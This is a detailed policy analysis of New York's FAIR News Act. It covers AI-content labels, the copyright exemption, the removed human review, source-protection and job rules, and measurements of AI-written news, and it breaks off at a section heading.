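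For television and radio, the broadcasters have the stronger case. Even when a chatbot writes the script, a presenter performs it, a camera operator frames the pictures and an editor cuts them together. Copyright can protect this human work, so the finished segment is probably eligible for copyright even though the script isn't. The exemption would not apply mainly where no one performs or edits anything, as when a synthetic voice reads an AI-written bulletin.

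Purnell's claim is too broad for print and online news as well. Uses such as transcription and research never raise the copyright question, because they don't trigger the label rule. Stories are hard to classify only when someone has made modest changes to an AI draft, not when they are published straight from the chatbot or thoroughly rewritten by a reporter.

Within that group, though, Purnell is right about the uncertainty. The Copyright Office decides case by case and says that "few bright-line rules are possible". It also decides slowly, after correspondence with the applicant, while an editor may have ten minutes to decide. Many newsrooms are likely to produce this kind of story, because tidying up a chatbot's draft is the obvious way to save time.

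Registering a story would give a publisher some protection, since a certificate creates a legal presumption that the work contains copyrightable authorship. But the publisher would have to disclose any substantial AI-generated material in the application, and few newspapers would register a routine story such as a report on a swimming pool.

The defensive labelling that Purnell predicts seems unlikely. The act requires labels only on content that is not eligible for copyright, so labelling a story would suggest that anyone could copy it. A precautionary label wouldn't forfeit an existing copyright, but a rival accused of copying the story would cite the label in its defence. Publishers who license their work, or who want to sue AI companies for copying it, would have good reason to label as little as possible.

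Publishers could also have a person rewrite the draft, an option Purnell leaves out. This takes staff time, but less than reporting the story from scratch, and it gives the publisher a copyright as well as an exemption from labelling. Of the clause's possible effects, its sponsors would probably like this one best, provided the person rewrites more than a token sentence or two.

Even then, the exemption would be a poor guide to the human oversight Fahy cares about. A reporter might spend six months obtaining documents about unsafe nursing homes, then have a chatbot write the article from her notes. Copyright doesn't protect the facts she found, so the article would need a label unless her own phrasing survived in it. A blogger who asked a chatbot for a story about a celebrity's divorce, checked nothing and rewrote it in his own words wouldn't have to label his. Only the human review rule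 in the February version dealt with checking.

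## What would the human review rule have required, and does such review work?

The human review rule was the part of the February version that most directly addressed Fahy's worry about news that no human oversees. The legislature removed it before passing the bill.

### What section 1154 required

The rule was a single sentence, section 1154. It would have required a "human worker" to review, before publication, any news content, including stories, audio and images, created "in whole or in material part" by generative AI. The worker needed authority to "approve, deny, or modify any decision recommended or made by the automated system", in the words of the New York State Senate's print of July 2025. The State Assembly's companion bill had almost identical wording.

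"In material part" covers more than the label rule's "substantially". If Fahy is right that "substantially" usually means most, an item needs a label only when AI made most of it, but even a small part can be material. Imagine that a reporter writes a 900-word profile of a mayoral candidate, except for a 100-word chatbot summary of the candidate's voting record. AI made a ninth of the article, so it needs no label. But voters may rely on that summary more than on any other passage, so the article would probably have needed a review. The bill defined neither term, and a court could have drawn the line elsewhere.

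The end of the sentence made the rule's scope less certain, because it required review before content could be "published with the disclosure" that the label rule required. A publisher could have argued that only labelled content needed a review, so a story covered by the copyright exemption would need neither a label nor a review. That argument is weak, because it would make the words "in material part" redundant and because the exemption removed only the duty to label.

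The sponsors described the reviewer more strictly than their bill did. The New York State Senate's February 2026 announcement and the joint union memo in the Writers Guild of America East's *Memorandum in Support* both refer to an employee "with editorial control". The printed bill required only a worker with authority over the system's "decisions", a word that suits software for screening job applicants better than a chatbot that writes a story. A freelancer could have qualified. The reporter who had prompted the chatbot could also have qualified, because the bill didn't require a second person.

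The rule didn't specify what a review involved, so an editor who only skimmed a story before publishing it would have complied. The Freelancers Union told lawmakers that the bill required "meaningful" oversight, but section 1154 didn't use that word. Newsrooms wouldn't have had to record who had reviewed what.

The February version also set no penalty for skipping the review and named nobody to enforce it. The attorney general's powers were added to the bill only after the review rule was removed, so no printed version contained both.

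### How the rule disappeared

The New York State Senate removed the rule in its first amended print, dated 28 May. The Assembly's December print listed a section called "Oversight of artificial intelligence systems", which its May print omitted.

On the legislature's website, New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) gives all three Assembly prints the same summary, which mentions only transparency requirements, even though two of the prints contained the review rule. Someone who relied on the summary could conclude that the rule had never existed. Some press accounts make the opposite mistake and still treat it as part of the bill.

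The sponsors don't seem to have published a reason for dropping the human review rule. Whittaker's report of the Senate debate doesn't mention the change, and the Ethics and Journalism Initiative notes it but doesn't explain it.

The best clue is an objection the bill's opponents raised while the long version was pending. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislation Impacts Station AI Use* argued that the rule would violate the First Amendment by stopping stations from airing AI-made content that no human had reviewed. The association was meeting members of both chambers at the time and hoped to negotiate changes, so lobbying probably played a part. But it also complained about the clauses on AI training and jobs, and may have cared more about those.

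Cost was another objection. Purnell (2026), in *New York's FAIR News Act Would Set the Already Struggling Journalism Industry*, listed mandatory review among the rules he said would "bury newsrooms under compliance mandates". The cost would have depended on what counted as a review, because skimming a story takes a minute or two, while checking every quotation can take an afternoon.

The broadcasters also argued that the rule was unnecessary because a local station depends on its reputation and so has a strong incentive to use AI properly. There have been enough public failures since 2025 to test both that argument and the unions' belief that a human reviewer would protect the public.

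### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index", which *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also distributed. More than half of the books on its reading list didn't exist. One was a thriller about a conscious AI system, credited to the real novelist Andy Weir.

The writer, a freelancer named Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and hadn't double-checked the results, according to *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025). He wrote the guide for King Features, a company owned by the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create material, but it wasn't clear who at the company was responsible for editing his work.

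Nobody at the newspaper checked the guide either. The circulation department had bought it to save money, without involving the newsroom, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. An executive at the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, admitted in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had never reviewed such inserts and had assumed that a supplier owned by a big publisher would have an editorial process. The *Inquirer*'s publisher said her newsroom had no part in making the guide. A book blogger spotted the fake titles a day after the *Sun-Times* published them.

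The broadcasters' argument about reputation fails in this case because a department outside the *Sun-Times* newsroom put the paper's reputation at risk to save money. An editor who had looked up even a few of the titles would have found the problem.

Section 1154 probably wouldn't have made anyone review Buscaglia's work, because he hadn't disclosed that he used AI. A publisher can't single out AI-made content for review if it doesn't know which content that is, so the only safe way to comply would be to review everything, including what it buys. The *Sun-Times* has since adopted roughly that policy, and its standards team and newsroom editors now review all licensed material.

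Editors can also miss hidden use of AI even when they read the copy. In August 2026 the *Financial Times*, which bans AI from the writing process, added a note to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because AI had condensed his draft before he submitted it. The paper's editors had worked on the column.

### Politico's unedited summaries

Politico's management knew that AI was writing the text and published it without an editor. The news site's union contract, ratified in 2024, requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. It also requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that would materially change jobs or could lead to layoffs. The union took the company to arbitration, a private process in which a neutral outsider decides whether an employer has broken the contract.

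One of the two products in dispute, "Live Summaries", posted AI-written updates on Politico's homepage during the 2024 Democratic National Convention and that year's vice-presidential debate. The arbitrator found that nobody edited the updates and that they bypassed the site's normal publishing system, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). They contained factual errors, which Politico didn't correct. The union also alleged that one summary had used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the site's style guide bars, and that someone had removed errors without a correction notice, Talking Biz News reported.

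The other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. These had headlines and cited articles by named Politico journalists, but no editor reviewed the reports, and the arbitrator found "glaring errors" in them. He ruled for the union on 26 November 2025, writing that AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief accepted the decision but told staff that "we must adapt quickly" to a shifting media landscape (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). In 2026, after months of talks, the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

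The details of the ruling come mostly from the winning side's press releases, though management hasn't publicly disputed them. The details are good evidence that unreviewed AI text can embarrass a professional newsroom, but because no editor checked the text, they don't show how many of the errors an editor would have caught.

The contract also had a party with the standing and the motive to enforce it, which section 1154 lacked. Even so, the ruling came 15 months after the union's first grievances. A state rule with no penalty and no named enforcer would have given Politico much less reason to back down. If the company had obeyed it, the rule might still have stopped the report tool, because editors could hardly review every report produced on request.

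### When the reviewer was the problem

Other newsrooms had a person who should have checked the AI's work. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, includes several of these cases and records what went wrong and how the publishers explained it.

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing made-up quotations from Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, was ill when he tried to extract exact quotes from Shambaugh's blog. One AI tool refused to process the post, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with paraphrases in his notes, mistook them for quotations and didn't check them against the blog. Ars Technica fired him. The article had a second author, as the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published*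 (2026) notes, but the false quotations were still published.

*The New York Times* made a similar error that spring. A reporter attributed a quotation to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI tool's summary of his views. The paper corrected it on 1 May, more than two weeks after publication, and said the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

As far as the public accounts show, neither article would have needed a label under the version that passed, because reporters wrote most of the text. The review rule might have applied to both, because an invented quotation is material even if it is short. But section 1154 would have let Edwards and the *Times* reporter each review their own work, so the rule would have added nothing unless their employers had chosen to require a second check.

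A review rule can fail even when everyone in the newsroom knows it. The Danish newspaper *Politiken* always requires a human to control and approve AI output, but in May 2025 it published an AI-generated fact box with false claims about an author's books and prizes. Someone had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, which draws on its archive, and nobody had checked the result. Another Danish paper, *Berlingske*, requires a journalist to process whatever an AI tool produces. A year after *Politiken*'s error, *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs from an article after an AI tool had invented quotes and experts. The tool was supposed to summarise an earlier article from the paper, but nobody had given it the text.

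The closest thing to a measurement of whether such review works comes from CNET, an American technology site. In late 2022 its editors began using an AI tool to draft short explainers about personal finance. The editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts before publication, which is more than section 1154 would have required. After outsiders found errors in one story, the same editorial team audited all 77 and corrected 41 (53%). A small number needed substantial correction, while others had problems such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names.

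CNET's editors had therefore missed errors that they could find once they looked. The tool was primitive by today's standards, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes in such simple articles. That wouldn't necessarily make review easier, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, a habit known as over-reliance, and the temptation grows as errors become rarer.

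Even experienced editors can fail to catch a chatbot's errors. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and former head of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used chatbots to summarise reports for his blog about journalism and trusted the summaries. A journalist could not verify quotes in 15 of the 53 posts, and Vandermeersch admitted in March 2026 that he had put words into people's mouths. The Columbia Journalism Review found it surprising that the fake quotes came from someone so senior, though fake quotes themselves were no longer a surprise.

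### What has caught errors

Editors have also stopped AI-made articles before publication. In June 2025 *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, delayed its food issue after its editors found that a writer who described two local restaurants in detail lived outside Canada. They then reviewed the other articles they had commissioned and strongly suspected that AI had written seven of them. When they asked for evidence, some writers supplied fake phone numbers for their interviewees.

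Another Toronto publication, *The Local*, exposed a freelancer who called herself Victoria Goldiee. Its executive editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, contacted a doctor she claimed to have interviewed, who denied it. Four other outlets, including *The Guardian*, had published her articles and later took them down. Hune-Brown called the *Guardian* piece impressive and said he could see why anyone would be fooled.

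Reading alone was much less effective. An editor at the *Mississippi Free Press* published a column by an invented author in April 2026 because nothing in it seemed unusual. He became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match. He investigated the author's background and pulled three more columns that showed similar signs.

These editors succeeded when they checked something outside the text, such as a phone number or an interviewee's memory. A reviewer who only reads the draft can catch clumsy phrasing and libel, but has little chance of noticing an invented quotation, because AI writes fluently enough to make it read like a real one. Section 1154 would have accepted a review with or without outside checks.

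Pictures are even harder to check. In May 2026 at least seven news outlets, including the *New York Post*, fell for an AI-altered image of Thai policemen in drag. The image came from a police station's own Facebook page, which is normally a good reason to trust a photograph.

Some publishers don't seem to read what they publish. In May 2026, *The Telegraph* ran a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping with a paragraph in the middle that appeared to be a chatbot's suggestion for subheadings.

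None of this gives a success rate for human review. Tobitt's list includes only cases that became public, so it leaves out false sentences that editors deleted before publication. To measure the rate, researchers would have to give editors AI drafts with known errors and count how many they found. The result would depend on whether the editors knew that AI had written the drafts and how much time they had.

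Scientific publishing has a similar problem. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University searched for invented references in papers indexed by PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Retraction Watch reported that the team found them in one in 277 papers from 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. A fake reference is about the easiest error to check, because a reviewer only has to see whether the cited paper exists, yet the researchers and journals missed these. The study was observational and concerned researchers, whose deadlines and habits differ from those of journalists. It also couldn't count fake references that were removed before publication. Still, it suggests that several educated people can handle a text without any of them checking it.

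### The European alternative

The European Union's AI Act also gives human review a role, but as a way to avoid the label. Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that they used AI. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that could pass as authentic, need disclosure even if an editor has reviewed them.

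The table shows how the three laws would treat an AI-drafted report on a town board's decision, published by a newspaper that takes editorial responsibility for it.

| What the newsroom did | February version | Passed version | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published the draft unread | Violation, even with a label | Label | Label |
| Checked every fact and changed nothing | Label | Label | No label |
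| Rewrote it creatively but checked no facts | Probably no label, and the rewriting probably counts as review | Probably no label | Probably no label |

The February version would have required checking, but a report that an editor had verified line by line would have carried the same label as one that an editor had skimmed. The passed version gives publishers a reason to rewrite, whether or not they check. Of the three, only the EU rule rewards an editor for checking a draft and leaving it unchanged. That is sensible if the purpose is accurate news, but it serves readers less well if they want to know that a machine wrote the words, because most AI text in an established newspaper could appear without a label.

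The European exemption requires someone to accept editorial responsibility, which helps against anonymous sites. A site like National USA, which falsely reported the bill's passage, would struggle to qualify because nobody accepts responsibility for what it publishes. The condition adds little for an ordinary newspaper, because the publisher already answers for its articles.

Like section 1154, Article 50(4) doesn't define an adequate review. It also gives publishers more reason to review carelessly than section 1154 did, because a quick click of approval could remove the need for a label. The first draft of a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in December 2025, tried to limit this by proposing that publishers document their reviews if they rely on the exemption.

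The magazine publisher Ventures Media shows why review records matter. In 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT found that the company's Belgian edition of *Elle* had credited articles to invented journalists with AI-generated portraits. The articles later carried a notice saying that AI had generated them and the editorial team had then reviewed and edited them. But an executive told VRT that the company was testing articles "entirely created by AI" that editors had not reviewed. Without a record of who approved each article and when, neither readers nor regulators could tell whether editors had reviewed a particular article.

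A stronger rule would specify the checks. It could require someone other than the writer to compare each quotation with its source and sign a record of the check. That would probably have caught the false quotes at Ars Technica and *The New York Times*. But it would also take up a good deal of a small newsroom's day, and the state would be prescribing how journalists edit, which would strengthen the First Amendment objection that the broadcasters raised against the much looser section 1154.

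## How would the February version have protected sources and jobs?

The human review rule applied to a story just before publication. The February version also covered earlier stages, when reporters talk to sources and employers decide which work to give to AI. The sponsors cut the protections for sources and jobs in the same May amendments, so the passed version has neither.

### The shield law

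New York's shield law, section 79-h of the Civil Rights Law, bars state courts and legislative bodies from punishing professional journalists for contempt when they refuse to disclose information given to them in confidence or to name the person who gave it. This protection is absolute, even if a case depends on the information. Other unpublished material, such as unused footage of a street fight, has weaker protection. A court can order a journalist to hand it over if it is highly material, critical to a party's case and unavailable elsewhere, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 79-H*.

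The *New York Reporter's Privilege Compendium* (Handman, Karanjia and colleagues, 2019) traces the law to 1970. Lawmakers extended it to freelancers in 1981 and added a waiver clause in 1990. Under that clause, a journalist who voluntarily discloses information to an outsider loses the protection for that information. The Digital Media Law Project's *New York Protections for Sources and Source Material* advises journalists to discuss confidential material only with reporters and editors at their own organisation.

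The shield law doesn't require a newspaper to store its notes safely, and it covers only proceedings under state law. In federal cases in New York, even confidential material gets only the weaker kind of protection, with a test much like the one above. In July 2026, after admitting legal errors, the federal government withdrew subpoenas that would have made three *New York Times* reporters testify about their sources for articles on President Trump's Qatari-donated jet, according to *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026). In November, *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (Stern, 2026) urged the Supreme Court to hear the case of a journalist whose sources a scientist was trying to identify through a subpoena.

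### What the source safeguard left open

The February version would have added a subdivision (h) to the shield law. In the New York State Senate's print, this subdivision would have required employers of professional journalists and newscasters to "establish safeguards to protect journalistic sources and confidential materials" that AI technology could access.

The bill gave no example of a safeguard. An employer could arguably have complied by banning staff from uploading confidential files, buying software that runs on its own computers, or emailing staff to ask them to be careful. The safeguards would have had to cover an almost unlimited range of tools, because the bill defined AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, a definition that could include the spam filter that scans a source's emails.

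The clause described the material as "gathered through location tracking, surveillance or any other means" but did not make clear who gathers it. It could equally refer to material that reporters gather themselves or to data that a newsroom's phones and software collect about them, such as records of their movements, which can reveal whom they met.

The bill set no fine for a breach and gave sources no right to sue. But the shield law makes information inadmissible if someone obtained it in violation of the section, so a lawyer might have tried to exclude evidence that leaked because an employer had no safeguards. That argument would have been novel, and it would not have helped a source whose boss had already read the leaked information.

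The sponsors' launch statement, in Writers Guild of America East's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce Legislation to Protect Journalists and the Public* (2026), described the clause as protecting confidential material "from being accessed by an artificial intelligence system". But the clause didn't forbid access, and it bound only employers. A freelancer who uploaded an interview to her own chatbot account would have had no duty under it, although the shield law covers her.

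### What can happen to an uploaded recording

Suppose a prison guard, promised anonymity, tells an Albany reporter that colleagues beat inmates. The reporter records the interview and uploads it to a chatbot to get a transcript. The AI company now has a copy of the guard's voice, and the terms of the reporter's account determine how long the company keeps the recording and how it may use it. If the terms allow it, the company can train its next model on the recording, and deleting the file later won't undo that. A hacker or a careless employee could leak the stored copy, and a court could order the company to produce it.

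Journalists have already exposed a source in roughly this way. Researchers offered the public free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and published the resulting conversations as a dataset called WildChat. Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched 650,000 of these conversations for *Developing Story* and found journalists from two news outlets, one in southern California and one covering a small Mediterranean nation. The journalists had pasted in press releases, other outlets' articles and, 16 times, interviews. One upload was a complete WhatsApp conversation that included a source's phone number and details of their children's health. The conversations stayed in the public dataset until Brigham and colleagues alerted its creators, who removed them. Commercial chatbots don't normally publish their users' chats, but a reporter can still paste a source's private information into any of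 them.

Court orders are a more ordinary risk. On 5 January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case that news organisations helped bring, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had to remove users' identities first, but that may not hide a source, since a description of the guard's job and shift could still identify him.

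David Bodney, a media lawyer, said in the Howard Center's *Could journalists’ AI prompts be subpoenaed?* that a reporter's prompts would be "a roadmap into the reportorial process" for an opponent. He thinks a reporter has a better chance of keeping them secret in a lawsuit between other people than in a libel case against her. He advises journalists to assume that anything they write down could come out.

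Uploading might also waive the shield law's protection. No New York court seems to have ruled on that, but two 2026 decisions on other kinds of confidential material suggest different answers. In February, Judge Rakoff (2026) held in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* that a fraud defendant's chats with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged. Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties. Rakoff wrote that even if the defendant had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege, just as if he had told anyone else.

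In June a trial judge in Nassau County reached the opposite result in a business dispute, *Assini v Hayward*. Justice Fischer (2026) blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a man's prompts and uploads. She adopted another court's view that a company's collection of user data doesn't automatically end confidentiality.

Fischer's ruling is less reassuring for journalists than it looks. She applied the protection for material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts extending this protection to AI chats reason that a party loses it only by exposing the material to an opponent or making that much more likely. Under the shield law, a journalist loses protection by disclosing material to any outsider, which is closer to the rule Rakoff applied. A journalist could argue that a transcription tool is just equipment,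 like the email servers newsrooms have rented for years. A New York judge might well agree, given the state's tradition of broad protection for the press, but a reporter can't promise a source that one will.

A federal court in Colorado imposed a much more concrete safeguard when it barred confidential material in one lawsuit from AI tools unless a contract prohibits the provider from training on it or disclosing it. Subdivision (h) could have copied that condition and stated that using such a tool doesn't count as disclosure under the waiver clause. The second change would have helped journalists more than anything in the actual text. Neither change would stop a federal subpoena to the vendor, so the only reliable safeguard for the most sensitive recordings is to keep them off outside servers.

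### What employers would have had to do

Section 1152 would have required employers to tell workers "when and how" any generative AI tool was used to create content, and to describe each system and its purpose. An employer would have needed an inventory of its tools, including those that make transcripts. But the section had no notice period, so management could have told staff on the day it started using a tool. Staff would also have had no right to object.

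Without such a rule, journalists may learn about a tool from its output. At the *Tacoma News Tribune*, in Washington State, staff noticed a repackaged copy of a colleague's story about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that the AI rollout at McClatchy, the paper's owner, had surprised some of its journalists.

Section 1155 contained the other workplace rules. An employer would have needed to give notice, get consent and allow a chance to bargain over payment before authorising AI training on a worker's output. It could not have penalised anyone for refusing. A publisher that wanted to license its archive to an AI company would have had to ask the writers whose work was in it and leave out the work of those who refused. The bill didn't specify whether this rule covered writers who had left the company or died.

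Several memos in the Writers Guild of America East's packet called this a right to "opt-out", which is weaker because it lets the employer go ahead unless a worker objects. The printed bill required the worker to agree. The rule wouldn't have affected AI companies that copy articles from the web without asking the publisher, although the Freelancers Union named scraping as a risk to its members.

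The protection of existing union contracts would have made the least difference, because a contract already binds the employer. This protection covered generative AI and software that makes decisions about hiring, pay or dismissal. It might have helped if a company claimed that the wording of an old contract didn't cover a new tool.

The displacement ban was the most drastic rule. The use of generative AI could not result in anyone losing a job, regular hours, wages or benefits. Even if nobody lost any of these, it could not result in a "transfer of existing duties and functions previously performed by employees or workers". Read literally, this would have stopped newsrooms from giving AI any existing task that staff had done, even one a copy editor wanted to give up, such as writing photo captions. AI transcription might also have broken the rule, because reporters used to type up their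 own interviews. The New York State Assembly's first print used "currently" instead of "previously", which would at least have excluded tasks that people had already stopped doing.

The bill didn't specify who had to prove whether AI had caused a job loss. If a newspaper buys an AI writing tool in March, loses its biggest advertiser in April and dismisses ten people in May, it is hard to know whether the tool caused the dismissals.

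Like the human review rule, the February bill's workplace rules set no penalty and named no enforcer, although Rebecca Damon of SAG-AFTRA called the bill "a meaningful, enforceable protection". A dismissed reporter would have had to persuade a court that the act implied a right to sue, because it didn't state one.

### The unions' reasons and the employers' objections

The unions' best argument was that contracts leave too many people out. The Freelancers Union told lawmakers that some unionised newsrooms had negotiated safeguards while "the vast majority of freelance workers remain unprotected". CWA District 1, a regional branch of the Communications Workers of America, wanted minimum rules for all workers to strengthen unions, which often met resistance when they tried to bargain over AI. It pointed to Business Insider, which in 2025 announced mass layoffs of unionised staff at the same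 time as it announced that it was fully embracing AI. The timing explains the union's alarm but doesn't show that AI caused the layoffs, which someone would have had to prove under the displacement ban.

Most of the individual newsrooms' memos follow one template, which lists disclosure to staff, public labels and human oversight but doesn't mention layoffs or sources. The long list of newsrooms therefore shows wide support for the bill but reveals little about how much their members cared about the displacement ban.

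The New York State Broadcasters Association made the fullest objections to the original draft. It complained that stations would have to renegotiate before training internal AI systems on their own content, and that this conflicted with federal copyright law, under which employers generally own the copyright in what their staff produce. The association also feared that a station might not be able to adjust its workforce once it used AI, and it argued that stations need AI to compete with large technology companies. Newspaper publishers sent their joint letter to the Speaker in early June, after the sponsors had removed these clauses.

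The broadcasters were right to worry about their workforce, mainly because of the bill's wording on transferring duties. Their complaint about training is stronger for some uses than others. The bill treated all training alike, although a station that trains a tool to search its old footage does little harm to its reporters, while a publisher that sells its reporters' articles to an AI company may be helping to build a product that competes with them.

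### Why the sponsors dropped these rules

The sponsors don't seem to have explained these cuts in public either. While the long version was pending, Rozic said in the New York State Assembly's *Fahy, Rozic, Coalition Urge Passage of NY FAIR NEWS Act* that it "safeguards against worker displacement". Pressure from the broadcasters probably helped to remove the training rule and the displacement ban. It doesn't explain well why the source safeguard and the disclosure to staff were cut, because neither was on the association's published list of concerns.

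The sponsors may have reduced the bill to consumer protection, though the evidence only hints at this. The amended Senate print no longer changed the Civil Rights Law, only the General Business Law, and the remaining duty was owed to the audience. The Writers Guild of America East later called what remained "legally sound", which may mean that supporters had worried about a court challenge to the provisions that were removed.

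### What union contracts already secure

Some journalists already have contracts with protections that the legislature dropped. In December 2025, NewsGuild-CWA (2025) counted more than 50 contracts with language on AI. At the publisher Ziff Davis, members won job and salary protections, a subcommittee on AI, and language that protects editorial integrity. Politico's contract, which the union enforced through arbitration, also covers AI.

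The displacement ban went further than Politico's clause, which lets the company introduce new AI tools once it has given notice and bargained. It looks more like the unions' opening bids. Unions at the Associated Press and a group of Gannett papers proposed 90 days' notice, no use of AI to reduce or eliminate union work, and no AI in work that is "editorial in nature" (Poynter, 2023). Elsewhere, bargaining is slow or unfinished. McClatchy and several of its newsroom unions began negotiating over AI in mid-2025, and the 427 members of the Hearst Magazines Union told New York's lawmakers in March 2026 that they were still fighting for safeguards.

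The NewsGuild-CWA is trying to win more such clauses through a national campaign called "News, Not Slop" ("slop" is slang for careless, mass-produced AI content). It launched the campaign on 1 December 2025, days after the Politico ruling, with a list of demands on ethical AI, according to NewsGuild-CWA's *Standing Up to Protect Journalism from AI Slop* (2025). The campaign included a town hall, rallies and a petition aimed at newsroom editors across North America. The petition, in NYC CLC's *Stand with NewsGuild-CWA Journalists and Demand News, Not Slop!*, objects to publishing AI's work "without a human behind it", but accepts that AI "can be a tool to support journalism", and the campaign doesn't call for a ban. The NewsGuild of New York counts the FAIR News Act as part of the same effort.

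### Whom a contract protects and whom the statute would have

The table compares a typical union contract that has AI clauses with the February version.

| Person | Union contract with AI clauses | February version |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter at a newspaper with such a contract | Protected while the contract lasts; the union can take the employer to arbitration | Protected on paper, with no named enforcer |
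| Reporter at a non-union newspaper | Not protected | Protected on paper, with no named enforcer |
| Freelancer | Usually not protected | Possibly protected, because the bill didn't define "worker" |
| Confidential source | Protected only if the contract covers source material | Employers had to set up some safeguard, but the source had no stated right to enforce it |

A union contract can set rules for the tools one newsroom uses, and the union has a reason to check that the company follows them. But such contracts reach few people, since the NewsGuild of New York represents nearly 6,000 journalists and media workers, while the Freelancers Union says its members include tens of thousands of freelancers in the media. Contracts also expire, and an employer can try to negotiate the AI clauses out of the next one.

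The February version would have covered non-union newsrooms and stayed in force until the legislature repealed it. But in practice it might have helped unionised staff most, because a union could have cited the statute in a grievance or in contract negotiations. A reporter without a union would have had to negotiate the price of her work as training data alone, and her employer could have waited for her to give in.

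The rules would have helped people without a union much more if the February version had named an enforcer, such as the attorney general in the passed version.

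## How much news is written with AI, and what do labels do to readers?

With the rules on sources and jobs gone, the bill's value depends on the label. A label is useful only if readers are getting AI-written news without knowing it and seeing the label helps them. Researchers have measured how often readers unknowingly get AI-written news much better than they have measured whether labels help.

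### AI in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest count so far. The team, led by computer scientists at the University of Maryland, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers posted online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, and ran each through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mix of AI and human writing, so roughly one article in eleven showed signs of AI.

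That average hides large differences between outlets.

| Articles, summer 2025 | Share that Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All newspapers | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |
| News in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* | 0.7% |
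| Opinion pieces in the same three papers | 4.6% |

AI use varied with ownership as well as size. Two chains of mostly small papers, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's papers were below 1%. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7%, compared with about 5% for stories about war or crime. The Northeast had the lowest regional rates, so New York's newspapers may use less AI than the national average. However, the act would also cover out-of-state papers that New Yorkers can open online.

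Most of the flagged articles in other languages were in Spanish. The high Spanish figure probably reflects AI drafting, and not just small bilingual papers using AI to translate reporters' work. Russell and colleagues tested whether Pangram mistakes such translations for AI writing by having an AI model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation was far more likely to hide AI use from Pangram than to make a human article look AI-written. An AI translation of a reporter's article, one of the uses that the word "substantially" leaves in doubt, would therefore often pass as human writing.

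In the three national papers, the share of opinion pieces that Pangram flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, mostly because of guest writers such as politicians, executives and scientists. Veteran columnists hardly used AI. Pangram classed nearly nine in ten of the flagged opinion pieces as mixed, so most would probably not need a label under Fahy's reading of "substantially" as "most".

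In June 2026 the Maryland team updated its public website, AI News Audit (2025), adding articles published up to 12 June and rescoring the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram. The announcement gave no new overall share, so the latest figure, 9%, is more than a year old, and the true share may well be higher now. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarises a separate analysis of more than 40,000 news articles that found a substantial rise in AI use, with local and college outlets adopting it fastest.

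Newspapers use much less AI than the web as a whole. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles and found that about half of those published since early 2025 were written mainly by AI. Pew Research Center put the share at 10% of all English-language web pages, old and new, in July 2026. Both samples include much besides news, so neither figure measures AI use in news alone. But the act's definition of news media covers newsletters and small websites that the newspaper audit left out, and the sites that copy the *Times Union* are more likely to be among those than among established papers.

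### How often newspapers disclose it

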